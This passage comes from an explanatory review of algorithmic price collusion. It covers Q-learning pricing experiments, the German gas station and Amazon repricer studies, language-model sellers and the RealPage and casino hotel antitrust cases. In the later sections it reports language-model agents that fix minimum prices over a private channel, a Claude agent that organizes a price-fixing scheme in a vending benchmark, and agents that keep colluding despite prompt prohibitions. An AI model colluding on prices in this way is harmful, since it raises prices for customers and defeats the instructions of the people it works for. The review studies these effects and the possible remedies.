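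Suppose both shops charge the high price unless shop A undercut shop B in the previous period. If it did, both charge the low price for one period. If a researcher tests the shops by forcing A to cut its price, B cuts its price in the next period, and both then return to the high price. The cut is unprofitable for A. With a discount factor of 0.95, A earns 0.368 + 0.95 × 0.223 = 0.580 over the two periods, compared with 0.658 if it had not cut.

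But B could undercut A in every period without any response from A, and would earn 0.368 instead of 0.337. Nothing deters B from cutting its price, and it charges the high price only because it never tries a lower one. In this example, forcing B to cut its price would reveal the problem. With more prices, a shop could deviate in many other ways, and a single forced cut tests only one.

Den Boer and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations of Q-learning agents in the two-price market. About 43 percent ended in a collusive equilibrium, meaning a pair of policies that punish price cuts and are each the best reply to the other. Yet both agents charged the high price about 75 percent of the time, so at least two-fifths of those high-price periods must have come from pairs that had not reached such an equilibrium. Reducing exploration more slowly raised the share of runs that reached one, but only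 to about 55 percent.

### Forced price rises and the return to high prices

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso applied a wider set of tests to 1,024 pairs trained in the 15-price market. They first turned learning off, so each agent followed a fixed policy. The original pattern largely reappeared. After a forced cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and both agents returned to their earlier prices or price cycle in 1,006. The cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. On average, the agent that cut its price gained 0.035 in the first period and lost 0.208 afterwards, a net loss of about half a normal period's profit.

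The researchers then forced one agent to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the rival responded by cutting its price, from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average, and both prices then recovered as before. A rival enforcing a high price would seem to have no reason to do this, since the increase sends it more customers. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already found price wars after price rises. They also found that agents may settle on outcomes worse than the competitive one and penalize any move away from them.

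Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, reply that punishing a price rise is consistent with genuine collusion. Under a *grim trigger* strategy, for example, a seller charges a high price until its rival charges anything higher or lower, then charges the competitive price forever. They do find it puzzling that agents learning by trial and error would learn to punish increases. The reply is sound but limited, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a punishment scheme may react to any change. The finding that agents also punish increases mainly shows that a price war after a cut is weak evidence that they are defending a high price.

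The return to high prices is also weaker evidence of collusion than it looks. The agents respond only to the previous period's pair of prices, and there are 225 possible pairs. Once both agents' policies are fixed, each pair of prices always leads to the same next pair, so prices must eventually settle or repeat in a cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs of agents, all 225 starting points led to the same final prices or cycle, so prices would have recovered from any disturbance.

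Training made prices return more often and faster. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled the agents' tables with random numbers, prices returned in 70 percent of trials and took 14 periods on average. With trained agents, prices returned in 99 percent of trials and took about five periods. But a quick return from any starting point does not rule out punishment either, because win-stay, lose-shift also brings two agents back to the high price from every starting point, and it can be a collusive equilibrium. To tell the explanations apart, researchers have to know whether a shop could profit from a better-planned deviation.

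### The most profitable deviation

In the original test, an agent cuts its price once and then follows its old policy, which often keeps its price low for several more periods. An agent that planned its deviation could do better, for example by pricing slightly below its rival while the rival's price recovered, or by cutting again whenever another cut would be profitable.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best such plan for every agent. Because the partner's policy was fixed, they could predict its response to each price and find the sequence of prices that earned the most after subtracting any losses from retaliation. The best plan raised discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. For an agent earning 0.322 per period, this would be equivalent to about 0.378, more than its share of the monopoly profit. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already using a best reply, and both agents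 were doing so in only one pair.

This is the strongest evidence that the agents don't have a full punishment scheme. Their responses make a simple price cut unprofitable, but an agent could still profit from better plans. High prices last because the agents have stopped exploring and neither tries those plans.

The result seems to conflict with the 2020 study, in which about half of the sessions appeared to reach an equilibrium and agents gave up only 0.2 percent of their profit on average. Calvano and colleagues concluded that even a very smart opponent would have little scope to exploit a trained agent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the earlier calculation as allowing an agent to change its price once before returning to its own policy. If that is right, the claim about smart opponents would still be wrong, but the two results are compatible, because an agent may gain nothing from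 one change and a good deal from a series of them.

Incomplete training explains part of the 17.5 percent gain. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five new pairs until both policies were stable, instead of stopping after a fixed time, the average gain from the best deviation fell to 10.4 percent. A forced one-period price cut remained unprofitable in all five pairs. Better training therefore brings the agents closer to a working punishment scheme. Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and longer exploration might reduce the gain further.

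### Unfamiliar rivals

A general strategy for collusion should also work against an unfamiliar rival that is willing to cooperate. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched each trained agent with a scripted rival that followed a grim trigger strategy, charging a high price until the agent undercut it and the competitive price permanently after that. Within four periods, 77 percent of the agents undercut the rival, and they never restored cooperation.

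The agents' simple design does not explain this failure, because punishment rules that the researchers wrote by hand in a table of the same size worked as intended. The trained agents had apparently learned how to price with one particular partner. The original partners could still have been punishing each other, since a threat can work between two agents without being a general strategy.

Agents from different training runs also coordinated poorly with each other. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched such agents at random 2,000 times, the collusion index fell from 0.67 to 0.13, and prices ended below the competitive level in 7 percent of the matches. The index averaged only 0.14 even among agents whose original pairs had settled on the same high price, because they had learned different ways of returning to it.

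Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, had found the same problem in a similar market with 20 prices. Their agents captured 70 to 87 percent of the possible extra profit with their training partners, but on average priced competitively against agents they had not trained with. The researchers attribute this to *overfitting*, meaning that a policy fits the details of its training data too closely to work elsewhere. In one comparison, two pairs of agents had reached the same high price but followed very different price paths after a forced price cut.

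Rematched agents can recover high profits if they keep learning, as those in the 2020 study did even without random exploration. Eschenbaum and colleagues also saw high profits return when agents continued to update their policies, but they thought the process was probably too slow to be feasible in a real market.

Rematching is therefore more useful for judging the practical risk than for defining collusion. Human cartel members may also rely on habits that a newcomer would not understand. But a firm that trains its agent privately can't expect it to charge high prices as soon as it faces a competitor's agent.

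### The defense of genuine collusion

Calvano and colleagues distinguish *genuine* collusion, in which agents keep prices high because they expect retaliation if they cut them, from *spurious* collusion, in which agents keep prices high because they miss a chance to earn more. Their main argument is that high prices appear only where retaliation is possible. They simulated two shops selling identical products that cost 1 per unit to customers who would pay at most 2. Agents without memory, which cannot retaliate, almost always charged about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Agents with memory also priced competitively if they cared little about future profit, but patient ones earned more than 80 percent of the monopoly profit.

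The effect of memory fits both explanations, because an agent that can't see past prices can neither punish a rival nor follow any other learned routine that depends on those prices. The effect of patience is harder to explain without some form of deterrence. It suggests that the agents' estimates of later losses help keep prices high, even though those estimates leave out many profitable plans.

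These agents' collusion may therefore be partly "genuine" and partly "spurious." Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call the deterrence incomplete because it works against a one-period price cut but not against the best available deviation. This seems the fairest reading of the evidence, but it applies to tabular Q-learning in one simulated market. Researchers have not yet run the full set of tests on agents that use neural networks.

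### Estimates that rise and fall together

In other simulations, prices rise even though the agents cannot punish each other. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied agents with no memory of past prices. Each agent chooses between cooperating (setting a high price) and undercutting (setting a low price), and keeps one estimate of the profit from each choice.

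Suppose both shops have been charging the high price, so each agent's estimate for it is close to the 0.337 that each shop earns when both charge it. One agent then tries the low price and earns 0.368. It keeps the low price, and the other soon switches too because the high price now earns it only 0.118. With both prices low, each shop earns 0.223, and the estimates for the low price begin to fall.

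The agents rarely try the high price during this time, so their estimates for it stay close to the profit it earned when both shops charged it. Once the estimate for the low price falls below that level, both agents return to the high price at nearly the same time. Because they switch together, each earns more than it did at the low price, which confirms its old estimate for the high price. Banchio and Mantegazza call this process *spontaneous coupling*. The agents explore independently, but their estimates become correlated because each agent's profit depends on both prices.

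As a result, prices alternate between high and low, with an average above the competitive level. This pattern depends on agents learning slowly about prices they seldom charge. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) explains that the high-price phases disappear when the exploration rate exceeds a threshold. Calvano and colleagues add that the agents learn to undercut if their starting estimates are neutral, or if they update the estimates for every price at once.

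### Low prices that agents stop trying

Agents can also abandon a good price too early. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes gave their agents very high starting estimates of what each price would earn. When an agent tries a price, it earns less than estimated, so the agent lowers its estimate for that price and tries another. This makes the agent explore without random choices, but it may not return to a price after a bad result.

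Suppose two shops sell identical products, and one tries a price of 1.30 while its rival charges 1.20. The first shop sells nothing, so it lowers its estimate of the profit from charging 1.30. If the rival later charges 1.80, a price of 1.30 would win every customer, but the first shop may never try it again. The agents in this study settled on high prices even when they had no memory or gave no weight to future profit, so punishment for price cuts could not have been the cause.

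When Calvano and colleagues repeated the experiment, they confirmed that high starting estimates alone led to high prices. Adding random exploration brought prices closer to cost. In *Artificial Collusion*, Abada and Lambin also suggest that insufficient exploration is one reason agents can appear to collude. In these cases, the agents have stopped testing the prices that would have earned them more.

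### Demand models that leave out competitors

High prices can also arise without reinforcement learning. Many firms estimate how their sales respond to their own price, then charge the price that is best according to that estimate. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, show how this can push prices above the competitive level when the demand model omits competitors' prices.

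Suppose two shops sell products that cost nothing to make, and each shop's sales are

sales = 10 − 2 × own price + rival's price

The competitive price is $3.33 and the monopoly price is $5. If a shop raises its price by $1 while its rival's stays the same, it loses two sales. But suppose that both shops' past prices rose and fell together. Each $1 increase then came with a $1 increase by the rival, which brought one sale back. The shop sees a net loss of only one sale and fits the model

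sales = 10 − own price

The price that maximizes profit in this model is $5. The shop attributes the combined effect of two price changes to its own change alone, so it underestimates how sensitive customers are to its price. Statisticians call this *omitted-variable bias*.

Firms' prices can move together without coordination. In the model of Baek and colleagues, firms first choose random prices independently, then repeatedly update their demand estimates and charge the price that looks best. If they start with similar prices on the same side of the competitive level, the updates push their prices in the same direction. The prices in the data are then correlated, which biases the demand estimates, and the bias persists.

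When firms start with the same average price and vary it very little, prices eventually reach the monopoly price if that average is below the competitive price or above the monopoly price. If the average is between the two, prices stay where they began. In the example, shops that first experimented around $2 would end up near $5, and shops that first experimented around $4 would stay there. Simulations based on the Greater Boston rental market, with different products and a more realistic demand formula, also produced high prices across a wide range of starting conditions.

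The effect is much weaker if firms keep experimenting with prices. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, studied sellers that add random changes to their prices. If these changes fade over time, prices can settle at many different levels, partly by chance. If the changes stay the same size, prices converge to the competitive level, although the sellers keep losing some revenue to exploration.

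Wu and Zeevi also compared sellers that include competitors' prices in their models with sellers that leave them out. Those that included them earned more in the long run, whatever their competitors did, and prices became competitive when every seller included them. A firm that can observe competitors' prices therefore has a reason to correct its model. For firms that can't, or that find the data too expensive to collect, the bias identified by Baek and colleagues remains a plausible cause of high prices, especially if they experiment briefly and then stop.

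### What the distinction changes for remedies

A remedy aimed at punishment may fail if prices are high for another reason. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes a way to stop Q-learning from settling on policies that punish deviations. Its guarantee assumes that learning converges, and it covers high prices that depend on the threat of punishment but not those that persist because agents have stopped exploring.

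Hiding competitors' prices from an agent to stop it from punishing price cuts could make matters worse. Firms that omit competitors' prices from their demand models can end up charging the monopoly price. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that agents shown only their own last price sometimes kept prices high even against agents they had not trained with, apparently because they had learned simpler policies. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) shows that such agents can also learn to punish themselves after a price cut. A regulator that checked only whether an agent used competitors' prices would miss this behavior.

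More exploration also has mixed effects. Continued experimentation works against spontaneous coupling and biased demand models because it gives agents current information about prices they rarely charge. But in the 2020 study, profits tended to be highest when agents explored extensively at the start and then gradually stopped. A rule requiring a long training period could therefore strengthen coordination, while one requiring a little exploration throughout would be more likely to weaken it.

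Changing which agents face each other is more promising where agents depend on a familiar partner. If firms regularly retrained their agents separately, each agent would face a new policy, and high prices would break down until the agents adapted. If adapting took 20,000 periods, agents that repriced every hour would need more than two years, so annual retraining could keep disrupting them. Agents that repriced and learned every ten seconds would recover in a little over two days.

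Firms could also make coordination easier by choosing compatible algorithms. The later version of *Artificial Collusion* notes that the standard experiments give both firms the same algorithm, settings and price choices, and start them at the same moment. Den Boer and colleagues argue that firms would probably need an explicit agreement to synchronize this closely. Eschenbaum and colleagues advise regulators to look for coordination in how firms design their algorithms. Such coordination could leave evidence in contracts, messages or the work of a shared supplier, even if the agents never communicate.

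## Evidence from real markets and from language models that set prices

Researchers can check these simulations against real prices, but they can rarely see which software a firm uses, so the best-known field study had to infer it from the prices. Language models are easier to examine because researchers can put several of them in one simulated market. Some have reached high prices within dozens of periods instead of hundreds of thousands.

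### German gas stations

Since August 2013, German gas stations have had to report every price change in real time to a public authority, which passes the prices on to apps and websites. Pricing software that its vendors describe as using AI became widely available there in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used the price records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to test whether the software weakened competition.

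No register shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in each station's behavior, as two of them explain in a summary (Clark and Ershov, 2023). They tracked how many times a day a station changed its prices, how quickly it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each of these four measures, they found the week with the sharpest break. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of its four breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

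Well-run stations may be more likely to buy the software and also earn more without it, so comparing adopters with other stations could mislead. The researchers instead predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand's headquarters may subsidize the software for reasons unrelated to any one station. This method fails if the brand changed its pricing strategy in other ways at the same time. In an earlier version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) also used the quality of local broadband, which cloud software needs, and got similar but somewhat larger estimates.

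Adoption raised a station's margin over the wholesale price by roughly 15 percent on average, and only stations with local competitors saw an increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Clark and Ershov estimate that increase at almost 40 percent, relative to markets where no station adopted. The estimate for two-station markets was 28 percent in Assad's first working paper and 38 percent in the 2021 version, while the Marketing Science Institute (2024) gave 30 percent when it announced a talk by Ershov. In the 2021 version, prices in two-station markets rose by 4 cents a liter when both stations adopted, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-liter tank.

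The stations' reactions suggest why margins rose only when both had adopted the software. Once every station in a market had adopted, each became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to answer an increase. A station that cuts its price then wins few customers before the other follows. If only one station has the software, it can still gain by undercutting a competitor whose manager reacts slowly. In the 2021 version, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted, and Assad and colleagues take the delay as a sign that the software was learning.

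### Repricing rules and unequal speed

Software can also raise prices by following fixed rules. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* studied sellers on Amazon that began to use repricing tools. At first, the sellers cut their own prices by about 17 percent, and market prices fell by almost 10 percent. The companies that supply these tools then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price in the hope that competitors will follow. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, prices eventually rose by 11.4 percent after a seller adopted a resetting strategy.

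If both effects occurred in the same market, the price of a $20 product would fall to about $18.07 and then rise to about $20.13. Resetting would therefore undo the benefit to customers and leave them paying slightly more than before the software arrived. Musolff's model predicts that the average price over a full cycle will equal the monopoly price, but such cycles were still relatively rare in the data.

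Sellers also differ in how often they can change a price. Brown and MacKay, in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, tracked the prices of allergy medicines at five large online retailers. Two retailers changed prices within the hour, one daily, and two early on Sunday mornings. The retailer that changed prices daily charged 10 percent more than the fastest one for the same products. Other differences between the retailers could explain part of that gap.

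Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, show how speed alone could raise prices, without any learning or agreement. In the previous section's example, two shops sell products that cost nothing to make, and each shop's sales are 10 − 2 × own price + rival's price. If one shop commits to software that instantly matches the other's price, the slower shop will sell 10 − 2 × price + price, or 10 − price, at whatever price it picks. Its best choice is then the monopoly price of $5 instead of the competitive $3.33, even if it cares only about today's profit.

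A natural experiment also suggests that unequal speed can raise margins. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied gasoline retailers after an antitrust settlement cut one firm off from detailed, frequent data on its rivals' prices. Competition softened and margins rose. A firm that cannot see a rival's price cut cannot respond to it quickly, so it is in effect committed to its own price.

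### Which explanations remain

None of these studies has direct evidence of whether the pricing software used reinforcement learning. On Amazon and at the online retailers, the software appears to have followed preset rules. For Germany, Clark and Ershov rely on promotional material in which vendors mention machine learning but give few details. They infer that many such products probably use reinforcement learning.

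Several explanations therefore fit the German result. If every station in a town used a fixed rule that immediately matched price cuts, undercutting would no longer be profitable, and margins could rise without any learning. The year's delay before margins rose supports the learning explanation, but managers may have spent that year adjusting the settings. The evidence on faster reactions is also partly circular, because the researchers used reaction speed as one of four signs that a station had adopted the software. The difference between how stations responded to price cuts and to price increases is more informative, because the researchers did not use it to identify adopters.

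The stations may also have shared a supplier. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems, and that the study's data could not show whether neighboring stations used the same product. A supplier with several customers in one town could coordinate them, or its product could react to the same news in the same way at each station. In Harrington (2020), *Third Party Pricing Algorithms and the Intensity of Competition*, an outside developer's software weakens competition even when only one firm in a market adopts it. The German data show no increase in that case, so this model does not explain the pattern by itself. The theory of unequal speed has the same problem, because it also predicts higher prices with a single fast firm.

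Better demand forecasting is a less likely explanation, because it should have helped stations without competitors too. Demand models that leave out competitors are also a less likely explanation, because the vendors say their software can take competitors' prices into account.

Better records of which companies use which software would narrow the list. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) matched large batteries in Australia's electricity market to the companies that supply their automated bidding, and argues that sharing a supplier makes competitors' bids move together. As of July 2026, the paper still described direct evidence on algorithms and collusion as scarce.

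### Ready-made strategies against unfamiliar rivals

Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, tested whether a firm would choose an agent that tends toward high prices if it had alternatives, which the German data cannot show. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learning agents in the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues, then sorted the policies by how well they colluded with their training partners and how well they held up against an opponent designed to exploit them. A firm in this experiment picks a type of policy and a learning rate, and its agent then competes against a rival it has not trained with.

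The two agents play for 10,000 periods, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. Luo and colleagues recorded the profits for every combination of choices and looked for equilibria, where neither firm would gain by changing its own choice.

Prices stayed high when both firms had a unit cost of 1. In one equilibrium, both firms combined fast learning with a policy that had colluded in training but could be exploited, and their profit gain was about 70 percent. In another, firms mixed that choice with more robust policies, and the gain was about 50 percent. The result was fragile, because when both firms had a unit cost of 0.8, the only equilibrium without mixing used policies that had colluded little in training.

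Unequal costs did more to stop high prices from lasting. When one firm's cost was 1 and the other's was 0.8, the lower-cost firm nearly always chose a competitive policy that hardly adapted. High prices had lasted despite a much larger cost difference in the 2020 study, but both firms there had to use the same learning method with the same settings. A low-cost firm that can choose its strategy has more to gain from undercutting.

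Collusion was also weaker over 3,000 periods (about a month) and when agents could start with pessimistic estimates of future profit. Luo and colleagues interpret such estimates as a belief that the rival is unlikely to cooperate. A firm that expects an uncooperative rival does best with a cautious agent, and two cautious agents compete more.

The researchers also tested a bandit method called UCB, which adds a bonus to the estimated profit of prices it has seldom tried. UCB agents facing each other kept prices higher than Q-learning agents facing each other did. But opponents could often exploit UCB agents, and Q-learning agents that started from random policies did well against most of them. A firm that expects varied opponents would have reason to avoid UCB, even though two firms that both used it would profit.

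### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without training in the market, and its parameters stay fixed while it does so. Each period, it receives a prompt with instructions and recent results and replies with a price.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) were the first to show clearly that letting language models set prices can lead to high prices. They put GPT-4 agents in the same two-seller market for 300 periods and told them to maximize long-run profit. The agents saw recent prices and their own short notes. They soon charged more than the competitive price, although they could not communicate and the prompt did not mention coordination.

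Luo and colleagues used newer models because the original ones were no longer available, and they could not reproduce this result. With a similar prompt and no price history, GPT-5 mini charged the competitive price unless the game began at high prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) found high prices, but only with some models.

Lee's market has four sellers, a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The sellers were the cheapest models from four providers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, all with reasoning off or at its minimum. Each saw the last 20 periods and its own notes of up to 40 words, but not the demand formula. Lee ran each of eleven combinations 20 times, for 200 periods each, and measured results over the last 50 periods. The table shows eight of the combinations, with profit gains again measured from 0 (competitive)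 to 1 (monopoly).

| Sellers | Average profit gain | Average price | Runs with a gain of at least 0.6 | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 17 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 16 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 5 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 4 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 19 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 | 14 |
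| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 5 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 3 | 5 |

The figure for GPT is negative because in 14 of the 20 runs, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that the sellers lost most of their customers. Four of the Gemini runs stayed at 3.00, the price every Gemini agent charged in the first period, and each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents' notes described this as a stable cooperative outcome. A regulator that looked only at profits would have mistaken both cases for competition, though customers were worse off than under a cartel.

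The design of the market matters too. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, GPT-5 nano mostly went straight to the competitive price. Their agents chose among four prices, the highest of which was the monopoly price, so prices could not rise above it, whereas Lee's agents could charge anything from 0 to 5.

When prices settled, they usually did so within the first 30 periods. If sellers reprice every hour, that takes a little over a day, whereas the Q-learning agents in the original experiment would need 97 years. The objection that no firm would wait for its agent to learn therefore does not apply to language models.

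### Who raises the price and who profits

In Lee's mixed markets, the seller that kept the price high earned less than the sellers that followed it. Gemini agents always opened at 3.00 and Claude agents at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which both models largely stopped reacting. Markets of Gemini and one other model ended at higher prices partly because they started higher.

When two Gemini agents faced two DeepSeek agents, Gemini's average price was 1.85 and DeepSeek's was 1.79. By charging six cents less, DeepSeek achieved a profit gain of 0.87, against 0.59 for Gemini. Across all two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. A legal rule that blamed whichever firm led prices up would therefore punish Gemini, which gained less than every model except GPT.

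The gap persisted because the leaders seldom retaliated. After period 30, when a rival undercut a Gemini agent, the agent lowered its own price in the next period only 22 percent of the time. For Claude agents, the figure was 18 percent. In this market, a seller that drops to 1.50 while the others charge the monopoly price raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. High prices seem to have lasted mostly because the agents stopped searching for more profitable ones, as in many of the Q-learning experiments. However, a cut to 1.50 might have provoked a stronger response.

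Mixing different models did not reliably protect customers. The average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that chance could easily explain. The market with one agent of each model was clearly more competitive. The other effects of mixing are less certain, because none is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. All four models were small and did little or no reasoning, so their ranking is weak evidence about the strongest current models.

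### Agents that can communicate

Communication makes coordination much easier. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents had the same wholesale cost and were each told to maximize their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin," and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

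Without the channel, the agents used a public list of offers to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching alone does not establish it, because competing sellers of identical goods also charge the same price. The agreed price floors are much clearer evidence of collusion. Anthropic does not report how far prices were above cost, how many games it ran or which models played.

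Anthropic attributes the result to conformity, the tendency of agents built on the same model to make the same choice in the same situation. Conformity can also work against collusion. In a repeated game where agents could cooperate or betray each other, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which lowered everyone's reward.

A cartel also formed in Vending-Bench 2, a benchmark from Andon Labs in which agents run competing simulated vending machines at one location. According to the news article *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, a Claude agent organized a price-fixing scheme, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. This is an anecdote from one simulation, so it doesn't show how often such schemes arise.

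### What prompts and price histories change

Fish and colleagues found that seemingly harmless differences in prompt wording changed how far prices rose. Their agents often wrote in their notes of concern about price wars, and the researchers identified this concern as one reason for the high prices. In Lee's results, DeepSeek agents mentioned price wars in 53 percent of periods, far more than any other model, yet their markets were among the more competitive, so a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its price.

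The price history in a prompt can affect a language model's pricing more than the instructions do. Luo and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini the record of an earlier game against a Q-learning policy that colluded well and was hard to exploit. Without any advice on strategy, agents with this record kept prices near the monopoly level when they played each other, while agents with no record mostly competed. Other agents received a record of games against an opponent that copied the player's last move, along with a prompt that suggested predicting the rival's strategy and responding to it. These agents could bring some rivals back to high prices after a long period of competition. If last year's prices were high, a firm that gives them to its model as background could therefore unintentionally lead the model to keep prices high.

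Telling language models not to collude may not be enough. Lee describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which two language models chose how much of each product to sell. Prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but enforcement from outside the models did.

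## Competition law and technical remedies

Competition law in the United States and the European Union does not generally forbid high prices. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American cartel law, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and courts require evidence of an agreement. Article 101 of the EU treaty also covers *concerted practices*, in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching a full agreement. Both laws allow a firm to watch its rivals' prices and respond independently, so two gas stations on the same road can keep prices high for years without breaking either law, as long as each owner decides alone.

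This gap exists partly because a judge can order two managers to stop exchanging price lists, but can hardly order them to ignore the risk that a price cut may provoke another. The gap also mattered less when sellers found it hard to coordinate without talking. In simulations, however, learning agents have reached high prices without any contact between their owners, who might not notice.

How the law applies depends on what the competitors share. They may use one vendor's tool that pools their private data. They may buy the same tool separately, with each copy using only its owner's data and public prices. Or each firm may run its own agent, and the agents may adapt to one another in the market. Recent court cases mostly concern pooled private data, while most experiments concern agents that share nothing.

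### Pooled data in the RealPage case

RealPage sells software that recommends apartment rents. The US government sued the company in August 2024 and later added six property managers as defendants, including Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Willow Bridge, landlords sent RealPage private data on their leases every day, including rents and renewals, and the software used one landlord's data to recommend rents to others. The government alleged that the landlords unlawfully shared this data and agreed with RealPage to align their prices by using its software.

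*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* presents the lawsuit as an example of software that learned from profit signals to act like a cartel. The complaint doesn't depend on that learning, because a fixed formula using the same private data could have led to the same allegations.

The Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage in November 2025, and a federal judge approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage may no longer use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, and may train its models only on private data that is at least 12 months old. A model can still learn how tenants usually respond to rents, but not how many apartments are empty in the building next door this week. RealPage also had to remove or redesign features that limited price decreases, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

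The settlement did not require RealPage to admit wrongdoing, and WSOC-TV reported that North Carolina's own case was continuing. Renters had brought a separate class action, and *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court approved a settlement in that case too. The defendants who settled deny the allegations, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The large payment does not establish how far the software raised rents, because the parties settled before any court decided the case.

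### The casino hotels

Guests of several Atlantic City casino hotels made a similar claim about Rainmaker, a room-pricing product from the vendor Cendyn. Lawyers call this kind of arrangement a *hub-and-spoke* conspiracy. The vendor is the hub, its contracts with the hotels are the spokes, and an understanding among the hotels is the rim. Without a rim there are only separate contracts, and a trial judge dismissed the case in 2024 for lack of a rim.

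On July 29, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit reinstated the guests' antitrust claims against the casino hotels. Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* describes the ruling in detail. The guests alleged that the hotels continuously sent Cendyn private data on room prices and occupancy, and accepted its recommended rates 90 percent of the time. Rates rose by $15 to $60 while occupancy fell. This is suspicious because a casino hotel also loses gambling revenue when a room is empty, so a hotel acting alone would have had good reason to cut its rates.

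Two parts of the ruling could help later plaintiffs. The judges did not expect the guests to explain how the software worked before obtaining evidence from Cendyn. They also held that the hotels' right to override a recommendation did not defeat the claim. Wolters Kluwer's *The Reasons Some Courts Have Dismissed Antitrust Claims* lists three earlier decisions in which users' control over their own prices had counted against the plaintiffs. The guests still have to prove their allegations, since the appeals court decided only that the case could proceed.

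### The same software without pooled data

In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, instead upheld the dismissal of a case about Las Vegas hotels that used the same Cendyn software. The guests who sued alleged that the hotels gave Cendyn private data, but not that Cendyn used one hotel's data to advise another. They dropped their hub-and-spoke claim on appeal. Their remaining argument was that the separate software licenses together harmed competition, and the judges rejected it because each hotel remained free to set its own rates.

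The Third and Ninth Circuits considered different claims about different alleged facts, so their conflict is narrower than some commentary implies. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes the Third Circuit as breaking from the Ninth, and *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the Supreme Court might take up the question. Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that claims of an agreement among users can survive if the software pools competitors' private data, and fail if it doesn't. On that view, gas stations that separately bought the same pricing software would probably be safe unless someone could show that they chose it together.

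The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge would bar the company from agreeing with other landlords, even tacitly, to use a particular pricing product. Such an agreement is close to the coordination over algorithms that den Boer and colleagues thought firms would need in order to collude, but the ban would bind only Willow Bridge.

Two state laws from 2025 have a wider reach. California's Assembly Bill 325 covers pricing tools that two or more firms use and that rely on competitors' data, even if that data is public. It also makes bringing a case easier, but plaintiffs must still show a conspiracy, or that someone coerced a firm into adopting the tool's price. New York's law covers only residential rents but is stricter. A landlord can break it by knowingly following recommendations from software that collects and analyzes data from two or more owners. Neither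 law clearly covers an agent that one firm trains for itself on its own sales and its rivals' posted prices.

### Collective dominance in Europe

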